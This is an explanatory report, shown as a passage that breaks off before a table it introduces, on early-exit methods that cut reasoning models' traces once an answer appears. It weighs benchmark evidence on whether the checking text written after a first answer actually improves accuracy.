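# What early exit and reflection pruning show about verification in reasoning models

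## What does a reasoning model do after it has found an answer?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long working before it replies. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. The working, called the *reasoning trace*, sits between a start-of-thinking marker and an end-of-thinking marker, and the reply to the user follows. OpenAI's o1 made this kind of model famous in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, gave researchers a strong reasoning model whose traces they could read and cut.

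The end-of-thinking marker is a token like any other. The model produces it when it becomes a likely continuation, which need not be when an answer first appears. The trace usually continues past the answer, and much of the additional text reads as checking. Generating this text takes time and costs money, so engineers have looked for ways to avoid it. The most direct is *early exit*, in which a program inserts the end-of-thinking marker before the model would have written it, and the model then replies from whatever the trace contains so far.

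### Where the checking comes from

Two kinds of training produce reasoning models. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers adjust the model to make each next token in a set of example traces more likely. The model learns the format and style of the examples, including any checking they contain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says DeepSeek-R1's training started this way, on a few thousand examples, to teach the model to put its reasoning between the markers and to make the training that followed more stable.

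*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), trains the model on its own attempts instead. The model answers a question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more likely.

DeepSeek's researchers describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) a sister model, R1-Zero, that had no SFT at all. For each question they drew 16 attempts and gave each one a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer in the correct format. The push that training then gave to attempt $i$ depended on how it compared with the other attempts at the same question:

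$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Over the course of training, accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Nobody had asked for re-checks. (The base model had read plenty of reasoning text beforehand, so the habit need not have come from nowhere.)

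The formula gives one number to a whole attempt. If a trace reaches the answer in its third line and then checks it four times, all four checks get the same number as the third line, whether or not they contributed anything. The reward also has no term for length, so plain RLVR can preserve useless checks along with useful ones. The checks may still help, but their presence is poor evidence that they do.

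To train the final DeepSeek-R1, the team sampled responses from a model partway through this process, kept only the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them for another round of SFT. The final model was therefore trained on checks that the earlier model had written in its responses.

### One trace, step by step

Suppose a model is asked, "A baker packs 17 boxes with 24 rolls in each. How many rolls is that?" Here is a short, invented trace with the typical structure.

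| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Working, ending in the first candidate answer | I need 17 × 24. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so that makes 408. |
| Recomputation | Wait, let me check. 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. Yes. |
| Second method | Or go through 25: 17 × 25 = 425, take away 17, and that's 408 again. Good. |
| Final reply, after the end-of-thinking marker | The baker has packed 408 rolls. |

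A *candidate answer* is any answer to the question that appears in the trace, right or wrong. The first one here is 408. *Reflection* is text in which the model goes back over its earlier work, and a *verification passage* is reflection that follows a candidate answer and is worded as a check on it. The recomputation and the second method are both verification passages.

The detour through 25 is a better check than the recomputation. The recomputation repeats the same three steps, so it might catch a slip in the addition, but a model that got 17 × 4 wrong once could easily get it wrong again. The detour uses a different product, so a mistake in 17 × 4 would make the two answers disagree. Neither check would help if the model had misread the question.

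*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls reflection *confirmatory* if it leaves the candidate answer unchanged, even if that answer is wrong, and *corrective* if it changes a wrong candidate to a right one. The paper counts everything between one candidate answer and the next as reflection, not just text explicitly presented as a check. Both checks on the rolls are confirmatory. If the first line had given 398 and the detour 408, and the model had settled on 408, the detour would have been corrective.

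Real traces are similar but longer. One of the SFT examples in *DeepSeek-R1* is a contest problem about finding the only positive integer n that makes a certain minimum a whole number. The trace finds n = 12, substitutes it back, gets exactly 145, and then checks whether any other n would work. It rules this out because the problem says the answer is unique, although the algebra a few lines earlier had already eliminated the alternatives. In a programming example, the trace drafts a complete small class, works through the sample inputs by hand, considers the case of an empty string, and ends with the same code it had drafted.

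In the invented trace, more than half the text comes after the first 408, which is only a slight exaggeration. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) report that 41 to 52% of tokens across five models come after the answer is within reach.

### Four meanings of "idle"

This report examines an argument about the text a model writes after it has found an answer. If that text were useful, removing it should lower accuracy. Removing it barely lowers accuracy, so the text must be almost useless.

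The measurements behind the second premise have problems of their own. But the first premise is already doing a lot, because it treats "work" and "effect on the accuracy score" as the same thing. Someone who calls a verification passage idle could mean any of the following:

- *In this trace*, the passage changed nothing. Delete it and the reply is the same.
- *On average*, passages of this kind change little. Delete them from thousands of traces and the accuracy barely moves.
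- *For learning*, the passages add nothing. A model trained on traces without them, or trained without writing them, turns out just as good.
- *For a reader*, the passage is no evidence. Someone who has read it has no more reason to trust the answer, or to doubt it, than someone who hasn't.

A result on one of these does not settle the others. Neither check on the 408 rolls changes the answer in that trace, but similar checks may change answers across the next thousand questions. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to single traces. If checking repairs ten answers in a thousand and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same even though checking decided the outcome in twenty traces.

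Kang and colleagues found that reflection rarely changed a model's answer in use, but that models fine-tuned on traces with more reflection scored higher. These findings are compatible because the first is about the traces a finished model writes and the second is about the traces used to train it. Confusing the two may explain part of a standing disagreement. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast researchers who hold that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing with others who find it mostly superficial, and they use Kang and colleagues' distinction between use and training to reconcile the two views.

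A check that confirms an answer doesn't change it, but can still give the reader good evidence that the answer is right. How good depends on how often the check would have agreed if the answer had been wrong. Agreement from the detour through 25 is strong evidence if the detour nearly always exposes a wrong product, but it is no evidence if the model writes "Yes" after every recomputation, whatever the numbers. Comparing accuracy before and after a cut can't distinguish these cases, because the answer stays the same in both. People do read traces, and Min and colleagues point out that products often show them to users as explanations of an answer or of an agent's actions.

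### The tests behind the numbers

Nearly all the evidence consists of scores on a few public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

| Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems in grade-school arithmetic, 1,319 in the test set |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in five levels of difficulty |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 30 hard problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer |
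| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems; a program passes if it gives the right output on a set of tests |
| TruthfulQA | Questions on which a popular misconception suggests a false answer |

Two features of these test sets affect how small losses in accuracy should be interpreted. Strong models get more than 95% of MATH-500 right, so there is seldom an error for a check to find. A year of AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so careful studies run each problem many times. Kang and colleagues ran each one 32 times.

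### The origin of the claim

The claim that reasoning models waste effort after finding the answer goes back to December 2024, when *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) named the problem *overthinking*. The paper's main example was the question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 within 39 tokens but went on to use 901 in total, giving the answer 13 times. It counted objects, subtracted to check the sum, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. The team identified seven different strategies among the 13 solutions and classed the rest as repeats. On this question, o1-like models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary models.

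The team had another language model split each response into "solutions", stretches that each contain an explicit answer. They did this for QwQ and, in a revised version of the paper, for DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of elementary-school problems called ASDIV. Most responses contained two to four solutions. Responses to easier problems tended to contain more, with QwQ averaging 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the two hardest. The second solution often went over the first using the same method, while the third was more likely to use a new one.

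Chen and colleagues found that when a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. They concluded that later solutions add little accuracy and that the waste is worst on easy problems. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that R1 still overthinks simple questions. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) then extended the measurement beyond mathematics, starting from a definition based only on length. On hard problems, reasoning models often do the opposite and drop a promising line of reasoning too early, according to *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), a paper by some of Chen's team.

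The 92% figure describes average behaviour, so at best it bears on one of the four meanings, and even there it is weaker evidence than it sounds. In up to 8% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. QwQ's total error rate on MATH-500 was 7%, so correcting even a few per cent of answers would matter. The figure also doesn't show how often the model found the right answer and then abandoned it, because those responses still count as containing a correct one.

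Chen and colleagues' remedy suggests that they saw some value in the later solutions. They trained QwQ to prefer trimmed versions of its own traces. Trimming to the first correct solution cut the average MATH-500 response from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they kept one more correct solution as a re-check, responses averaged 1,331 tokens and accuracy was 92.8%. They adopted the version with the re-check. The two versions differ by nine questions out of 500, so chance could explain much of the gap, but Chen and colleagues read it as a sign that hard problems need more reflection.

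They measure waste by *outcome efficiency*. For a response that contains a correct solution, this is the number of tokens up to and including the first correct one, divided by the number of tokens in the whole response. A response with no correct solution scores zero, and a benchmark's score is the average over all its questions. For 2 plus 3 the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH-500 the average was 52.3% for QwQ and 51.0% for R1. Everything after the first correct solution counts as waste by definition, even a check that would have caught an error had there been one. The measure also requires an answer key to identify the first correct solution. A program that has to stop a trace while the model is still writing doesn't have one, so it must rely on signs in the trace or on the model's own probabilities.

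## How does a method decide that a trace can stop?

Early-exit methods differ mainly in the sign they look for. The machinery around the sign is much the same everywhere, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe it as a loop that a program runs while the model writes:

1. The model writes the next piece of the trace.
2. The program checks whether the trace has reached a *checkpoint*, such as the end of a sentence, a fixed number of tokens, or a word like "wait". If it hasn't, the model keeps writing.
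3. At a checkpoint, the program estimates whether the text so far is enough to answer from.
4. A stopping rule turns the estimate into a yes or a no, usually by comparing it with a threshold. After a no, the model carries on from where it was.
5. After a yes, the program adds the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its reply.

If the rule never says yes, the trace ends where the model ends it.

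Many methods handle step 3 by *forced answering*. The program takes the trace so far, adds a phrase such as "Final answer:", and has the model complete it. The added phrase and its completion are a *probe*, and the answer in the completion is a *trial answer*. The program then discards the probe, so it doesn't become part of the trace. A candidate answer, by contrast, is one the model writes in the trace unprompted. A program can get a trial answer at any point, even before the model has worked anything out, because a language model will complete almost any sentence.

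Step 5 is less reliable than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model whose trace ends at an unusual place may continue deriving and checking in its reply, so ending the trace doesn't necessarily eliminate the checking.

### Trial answers that must agree

One natural sign is that the trial answer has stopped changing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built a method on this idea that later papers call Dynasor-CoT. At regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, the program adds "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. If $y_k$ is the trial answer at checkpoint $k$, the program computes how many of the last $w$ trial answers equal the newest one:

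$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

The program stops the trace when $C_k$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. With $w = 3$ and $\tau = 1$, the last three trial answers must be identical. If a probe's output contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", the program leaves that answer out of the count.

Fu and colleagues' method was motivated by how DeepSeek-R1 handled problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Its median trace was about 2,700 tokens long, but when forced to answer early, the model could typically give the correct answer after 830. On three smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, Fu and colleagues report that the method used 11 to 29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy.

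They also offer a proof that stopping is safe. It shows that enough agreeing probes reveal when the model's distribution over answers has stopped changing, but it assumes that a distribution that has stayed the same for long enough will never change again. A trace that settles on a wrong answer for 500 tokens and then finds the mistake may break this assumption, and checks are supposed to find such mistakes.

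Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, probe for a trial answer after every sentence and stop the trace after ten identical answers in a row. With this rule, QwQ-32B used 45% fewer tokens on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0%. On 100 problems from MATH-500, the same rule cut 77% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 98% to 59%. Liu and Wang conclude that agreement among trial answers is too shallow a signal for harder tasks.

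The rule probably went wrong by stopping many traces before the model had reached any answer to check. On average it left 684 tokens out of 2,997, or 23%. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, an earlier QwQ model needed about half of its response to reach a first correct solution.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) suggests why ten trial answers can agree before the model has an answer. It compares two differently worded probes at the same points and finds that in the first tenth of a trace they return different answers 54% of the time. An early trial answer depends heavily on the wording of the probe, so a program that repeats one wording can get the same guess over and over. The paper also examines 736 traces in which three probes in a row had agreed on something other than the eventual answer. Of these, 620 (84%) ended with a correct answer, which stopping at the early agreement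 would have missed. The 84% is not an error rate for agreement rules, because the sample includes only traces whose answer later changed.

### Agreement plus repetition

Min and colleagues designed their method, PUMA, to avoid stopping at such premature agreement. PUMA looks for a sign in the reasoning before it asks for any answer. A small language model converts each step $r_t$ of the trace into a vector $f(r_t)$, and the program compares the vector with that of the step before:

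$$s_t = \cos\big(f(r_{t-1}), f(r_t)\big)$$

If $s_t$ exceeds 0.35, the program flags the step as a repetition. Min and colleagues trained the small model to separate steps that make progress from steps that restate or re-derive something, because an off-the-shelf similarity measure could mistake progress for repetition when two steps share a topic.

A flag only triggers a probe. The program gets a trial answer $A_1$ with a confidence $C_1$ (how likely the model found its own tokens), waits for the next flagged step, and gets $A_2$ and $C_2$. It stops the trace if

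$$C_1 > 0.98, \qquad A_2 = A_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_2 \ge C_1 - 0.03.$$

The method also has a fallback for traces that repeat themselves without passing this test. After 50 steps, a run of consecutive repetitions ends the trace if the best confidence so far is above 0.8.

Min and colleagues report that PUMA saves an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models and five benchmarks while preserving accuracy. They count roughly half of all tokens as coming after the model reaches the answer it will finally give, right or wrong, but that point can be identified only once the trace is finished. PUMA therefore generates some of those later tokens while waiting to see whether the current answer is the last one.

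### Confidence in a single trial answer

DEER, the method of Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, needs only one trial answer. Its checkpoints are words such as "wait", where the model turns from one line of thought to another. At each of them the program forces an answer and measures how sure the model was of the tokens in it. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, write this confidence, for a trial answer of $l$ tokens, as

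$$C = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{l} \max_{v}\, p(v \mid \text{question, trace, probe}, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right)^{1/l}$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$ are the answer tokens so far, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The program multiplies together the probabilities of the most likely token at each position and takes the $l$-th root, which gives their geometric mean. The root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If $C$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the trace stops.

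The 2025 version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* reports that, across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, its method shortened traces by 19.1 to 80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0%.

This test is weak because $C$ measures how predictable the answer's tokens are, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Once a trace contains "so that makes 398", a trial answer can simply copy the number, and $C$ may be very high even if the number is wrong. *GLOBE* (2026) reports that when a trial at the word "wait" passed a similar confidence test, its answer was correct only about three times in five. Beyond 800 tokens, the share of passed tests with a correct answer fell from 78% to 45%, while the average confidence stayed near 0.80. Some of this fall may be due to selection, since easy questions tend to finish sooner and leave the hard ones running. But the same selection occurs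 when a program uses a fixed threshold, which doesn't adjust for it.

### One trace under two rules

These rules can treat the same text differently, as the question about the baker's rolls (17 boxes, 24 in each) shows. In this version, with invented numbers, the trace is 300 tokens long. The first candidate answer comes at token 110, followed by a recomputation up to token 180, the detour through 25 up to token 250, and some closing remarks.

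DEER uses a confidence threshold of 0.95 to decide when to stop. The agreement rule probes every 64 tokens and stops after three identical trial answers in a row. Each trial answer consists of four tokens (three digits and a closing bracket), and the confidence is calculated over the digits.

| Tokens so far | State of the trace | DEER | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No calculation yet; the next words are "Wait, is that 24 in each box?" | 418, confidence 0.69: continue | |
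| 64 | 17 × 20 = 340 | | 380: continue |
| 110 | 408; the next words are "Wait, let me check" | 408, confidence 0.99: **stop** | |
| 128 | Partway through the recomputation | | 408: continue |
| 192 | Start of the detour through 25 | | 408: continue |
| 256 | Both checks complete | | 408, third in a row: **stop** |

At token 40, the three digits of DEER's trial answer have probabilities 0.97, 0.55 and 0.62, so only the first digit, a 4, is fairly certain. The product of the probabilities is 0.331, and its cube root is 0.69. At token 110, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, and the cube root of their product is 0.99.

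DEER removes 190 tokens and uses 8 on its two probes, for a net reduction of 182, or 61% of the trace. The agreement rule removes 44 tokens and uses 16 on four probes, for a net reduction of 28, or 9%. DEER also removes both checks, while the agreement rule keeps them and cuts only the closing remarks.

Suppose the model mistakenly writes 398 at token 110. If its confidence in those digits is just as high, DEER stops there and the reply is wrong. Under the agreement rule, the trial answers at tokens 128 and 192 are both 398, because the recomputation repeats the error. By token 256 the detour has produced 408, so the last three trial answers do not all agree and the trace continues. The rule preserves the correction partly by luck, because with a probe every 32 tokens it would have collected three 398s by token 192 and stopped.

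### Uncertainty about the next token

A program can also skip the trial answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT* (short for "Entropy After Think"), place the end-of-thinking marker after the trace so far and look at the model's probabilities for just the next token. In most of their experiments they add "Final answer:" as well, so that this token is the start of an answer. The measure is the entropy of those probabilities:

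$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In Wang and colleagues' plots, entropy starts high, falls as the model works, and levels off at about the same point as accuracy.

To detect the levelling-off, the program keeps a moving average $M$ of the entropy and a moving estimate $V$ of its variance. It updates both at every paragraph break:

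$$M_n = (1-\alpha)M_{n-1} + \alpha H_n, \qquad V_n = (1-\alpha)V_{n-1} + \alpha (H_n - M_n)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, which worked for most problems, the estimates mainly reflect the last five paragraphs. Both estimates start at zero, so the program divides $V_n$ by $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ to keep early values from being too small. It stops the trace when the result falls below a threshold $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ requires steadier entropy, so the trace usually runs longer. Wang and colleagues tried 40 values of $\delta$, from 1 down to $2^{-39}$, to measure how accuracy varies with compute.

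The rule requires entropy to be steady, not low, so in principle it could stop a trace while the model is still undecided between two answers. Wang and colleagues instead report a failure to stop. On GPQA-Diamond questions that the model couldn't solve, the entropy often never settled and the method used up the whole token budget. Their main GPQA results cover only questions that the model eventually solved.

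Wang and colleagues report savings of 12 to 22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without loss of accuracy. They mainly compare the method with a fixed token limit for every question. The method also works from outside the reasoning model, because a small model on a local machine can read the trace and compute its own entropy. Wang and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters to stop Claude 3.7 this way. They expect the signal to be weaker for code, since the first token of a long program is a poor indicator of whether the program will work.

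### Asking whether the reasoning is enough

In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) have the model grade its own trace. Their method, DTSR, detects words that open a re-check, including "wait", "alternatively" and phrases that start with "but". They chose these checkpoints because such words often appeared in Qwen3-32B traces right after the earliest point at which the model could answer correctly.

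At a checkpoint, the program gives the model the question and the trace so far in a separate prompt, and has it rate from 0 to 100 how sufficient the reasoning is. The trace stops only if the score is 100. Lower thresholds reduced accuracy considerably because the model stopped too early. The program leaves at least 64 tokens between checks, since words like "wait" often come in quick succession and a second check would mostly repeat the first.

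On three Qwen3 models, Xiang and colleagues report 28.9 to 34.9% fewer tokens, with changes in average accuracy between −0.9 and +0.4 percentage points. Because the method needs no trial answer, it can also handle tasks with long answers. On LiveCodeBench it removed more than half of the tokens, and the paper describes the loss as minimal.

The design relies on the model judging a trace better when it reads the trace as someone else's work. Even if it does, the same model writes and judges the trace, so it could misread the question the same way both times.

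### Detectors trained to spot the answer

The remaining approach is to train a detector on finished traces, where the final answer is known. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains one to recognise when the model first reaches the answer it will eventually give.

Making the training labels is most of the work. For each finished trace, a second reasoning model

- reads the final answer from the reply;
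- finds the passage in the trace that first arrives at that answer;
- verifies that the passage really contains it, and searches again if it doesn't.

The program then locates the exact token $i^*$ at which the answer appears, and discards the trace if repeated searches fail. Nagle and colleagues first tried matching text patterns, but this gave many false hits because the same expression or piece of code can appear in many forms. Every token before $i^*$ gets the label 0, and the rest get 1.

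In the trace about the rolls, the labels switch from 0 to 1 at the first 408. If the model had first written 398 and later corrected it to 408, the labels would stay at 0 through the 398 and switch at the 408. The labels are based on the model's own final answer, not on an answer key, so if the model had ended on 398, they would switch at the first 398.

The detector itself is a copy of the model's last layer with a small classifier on top. It reads the model's internal activations at each token and outputs a probability $p_i$ that the answer has arrived. With $y_i$ for the label and $M$ for the length of the trace, training minimises

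$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[w_1 y_i \log p_i + w_0 (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ compensate for one label being more common than the other. At inference, the method stops the trace when most of the last ten predictions are 1. On test traces, the median gap between the predicted and the true position was 7 tokens.

Nagle and colleagues report that TERMINATOR shortens traces by 14 to 55% on average across four benchmarks. In 14 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark they tested, no other method in the comparison had both shorter traces and higher accuracy.

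Liu and Wang had earlier trained a detector, Learn-to-Stop, with a slightly different target. Its labels come from trial answers and become 1 only when the trial answer has reached its final value and no longer changes. If a trace goes from 408 to 398 and back to 408, TERMINATOR's label switches at the first 408, while Learn-to-Stop's would switch at the second, assuming the trial answers follow the text. On MATH-500 with QwQ-32B, Learn-to-Stop saved 32% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, a far smaller loss than Liu and Wang's agreement rule caused. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a detector whose target is instead whether an intermediate answer is *correct*.

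Both kinds of label depend on how the trace ended. When a model has just written its first answer, the detector has to predict from the activations whether the model will keep that answer. Training can help the detector recognize answers that look final, but its input doesn't include corrections the model hasn't written yet.

### What the probes cost

A probe takes time and tokens even when its result is "continue". The added phrase takes little time to process, because the model can read it in parallel and reuse its stored computations for the trace so far. Generating the completion takes longer, because the model produces it one token at a time.

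Probing a 10,000-token trace every 64 tokens takes 156 probes. If each completion takes ten tokens, the probes add about 1,560 tokens, so the method has to cut roughly 16% of the trace before it saves any. A trial answer to a programming problem may be hundreds of tokens long, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some run to thousands.

Methods that probe at "wait" can run many probes on traces they are unlikely to shorten, because a model may write "wait" dozens of times on a hard question, with low confidence each time. Min and colleagues counted every generated token, including probes, when they compared PUMA with other methods. DEER saved 40% of tokens on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, but on GPQA-Diamond with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B it used more than four times as many tokens as the full traces. Dynasor-CoT saved 31% on MATH-500 with the R1 model and used 9% more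 tokens than the full traces with the Nemotron model.

A shorter trace can take longer to produce. In Xiang and colleagues' measurements on MATH-500, DEER shortened the average output from 4,480 to 2,601 tokens but raised the time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. DTSR took 1.9 seconds. These are a competitor's measurements of DEER, and such timings depend heavily on the software.

Methods that generate no trial answer need less compute per check. EAT's check takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, and Wang and colleagues found that producing a single trial answer took more than 50 times as long. TERMINATOR runs its detector at every token, which slowed generation by 10.8% on Qwen3-8B and by 7.5% on Qwen3-14B, but the shorter traces saved more time than the detector added. On Qwen3-8B, the average time per question fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

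### How much checking each method leaves

The argument that checks are idle depends more on which text a method removes than on how much. The table shows the least text each method would normally leave after the first candidate answer, assuming its signal settles only once that answer is in the trace.

| Method | Text left after the first candidate answer, at the earliest stop |
|---|---|
| DEER | None, if the model writes "wait" next and the trial answer passes |
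| DTSR | None, if a reflection word comes next and the trace gets full marks |
| TERMINATOR | About six tokens, enough for a majority of the last ten predictions |
| PUMA | Two steps that the program flags as repetitions |
| Answer Convergence | About nine more sentences |
| EAT | Roughly five paragraphs |
| Dynasor-CoT, probing every 64 tokens | At least 128 tokens if three answers must agree, 448 if eight must |

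DEER, DTSR and TERMINATOR can stop a trace before any checking begins. The other methods wait for stability, and by then the model may have checked its answer once or twice. If Dynasor-CoT or PUMA shortens traces without losing accuracy, this suggests that the *later* re-checks did not improve accuracy on average. It is little evidence about the value of the first check, because the model often still writes that check before the trace is stopped.

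Answer Convergence showed on MATH-500 that the assumption behind the table can fail. When trial answers agree before the model has derived anything, a rule that stops the trace once answers are stable can cut part of the solution along with the checks. A drop in accuracy then doesn't show that the checks were useful, because losing part of the solution could also explain it.

Even methods that can stop at the first answer don't always do so. DEER cuts a trace where the model is confident and leaves the checks in place where it isn't. A small loss in accuracy under DEER therefore supports only the claim that checks usually contribute little when the model is already confident. Measuring what all the later text contributes requires cutting every trace at its first answer, regardless of confidence, and comparing the scores with those of the full traces.

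## How much accuracy is lost when the trace is cut at an answer?

Kang and colleagues made this comparison in October 2025 on one model, Qwen3-8B. They also measured how much the text after the first answer changed accuracy in traces that eight models had finished without interruption. If cutting at the first answer removed only the reflection, accuracy should fall by exactly as much as reflection raises it in the uninterrupted traces.

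### What changes after the first answer

The eight models range from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1-0528). Each produced 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams account for 1,920 of these, because each model attempted all 60 problems 32 times. The rest came from MATH-500, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems.

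To find the candidate answers, Kang and colleagues numbered the lines of each trace and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that stated an answer. A line also counted if only a trivial step remained, such as "N = 2016" when the question asks for the last two digits of N. A separate program then marked each answer right or wrong.

Four people reviewed 426 of the extracted answers, from 100 traces, and accepted 94% of them. The reviewers saw only lines that gpt-oss-120b had picked out, so the 94% doesn't measure how many answers gpt-oss-120b missed. If it often missed the first answer in a trace, the measured first-answer accuracy would be that of a later answer, reached after some checking.

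More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. But one trace can contain many reflections, so even a small corrective share can raise accuracy by several points. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per trace, with about six reflections after the first answer, and its accuracy rose by 5.2 points between the first answer and the last. If each repaired trace needed one correction and no trace got worse, the whole gain would come from less than 1% of reflections.

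Reflection raised average accuracy across the five benchmarks by between 1.4 points (DeepSeek-R1-0528) and 3.5 points (Qwen3-8B). Kang and colleagues report that 16.8 to 47.8% of tokens come after the first answer, although the averages in their appendix range from 15 to 41%.

The gain varied a lot between benchmarks. Across the eight models, it ranged from −1.2 to 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and from 3.4 to 8.6 on OlympiadBench. Part of the OlympiadBench gain may come from the scoring. If a problem asks for several values and an early line gives only one, gpt-oss-120b may record an incomplete answer. When the reasoning model later completes the answer, the change looks like a correction.

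### Cutting Qwen3-8B at its first answer

To decide where to cut the trace, Kang and colleagues trained a small model that reads the question and a single sentence of the trace, then predicts whether that sentence contains a candidate answer. The first time it predicts that a sentence does, the program ends the trace and Qwen3-8B writes its reply.

They also tested a version with a controller, another small model that uses only the question to predict whether the trace would include a corrective reflection. If the controller predicts one, the program stops at the third candidate answer instead of the first.

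| Benchmark | First answer in uncut traces (%) | Full trace (%) | Cut at first detected answer (%) | With controller (%) | Tokens saved by the cut / with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 28.7% / 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 23.2% / 21.7% |
| AMC | 91.6 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 36.5% / 34.1% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 49.4% / 37.6% |
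| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 28.4% / 19.1% |
| Average | 81.2 | 84.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 29.9% / 24.5% |

On average, the cut saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The controller recovered 0.9 of those points, mostly on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, but slightly reduced accuracy on AMC. Across stricter and looser thresholds, the results ranged from a 1-point loss with 12.0% of the tokens saved to an 8.1-point loss with 40.7% saved.

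The average loss of 3.8 points is close to the 3.5 points that reflection added in the uncut traces, but this is partly a coincidence. On AIME 2024, reflection added 0.4 points and cutting the trace lowered accuracy by 4.2. On OlympiadBench, reflection added about 7.5 points and cutting the trace lowered accuracy by only 3.3.

Detector errors can explain a loss larger than the gain. Because the detector reads one sentence at a time, it can mistake an intermediate result for an answer. In the problem about the baker's 17 boxes of 24 rolls, it might cut the trace at "17 × 20 is 340", leaving the reply to start from half a multiplication. Such a cut removes part of the solution, so the accuracy lost this way is in addition to whatever the checks contributed.

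Long traces give the detector more chances to make this mistake. If it wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand, and 300 sentences come before the first real answer, it cuts 26% of traces too early. This fits the table, where accuracy after the cut falls below first-answer accuracy on both AIME exams, which have the longest traces.

The detector can also miss the first answer and stop at a later one, after the model has done some checking. The loss is then smaller than the gain from reflection, as it was on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The model may also finish some of the checking in its reply. This was rare when Kang and colleagues cut correct traces at a known candidate answer to make training data. Fewer than 0.5% of the replies gave a different answer, but the researchers had selected traces in which the model kept returning to the correct answer, so there was little to correct.

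For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the text after the first answer raises accuracy by roughly three or four points on average. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain because they combine the effect of the checks with errors in locating the answer.

### Ten methods on the same traces

Nguyen and colleagues published a much broader test, which they call an audit, in November 2026. It covered ten early-exit methods, five models and eight benchmarks. The largest model was gpt-oss-20b.

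Each model first answered every question in full, with up to 32,768 tokens for the trace. A program then replayed the stored trace piece by piece and applied each method's stopping rule. When a rule triggered a stop, the model wrote a new reply from the text up to that point. All ten methods were tested on the same traces, so none could do better by getting an easier trace by chance. The token counts include the probes and the replies.

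The table gives accuracies in per cent for two of the five models. Methods that compare complete trial answers have no entry for code, because Nguyen and colleagues judged that generating a whole program at every checkpoint would take too much compute.

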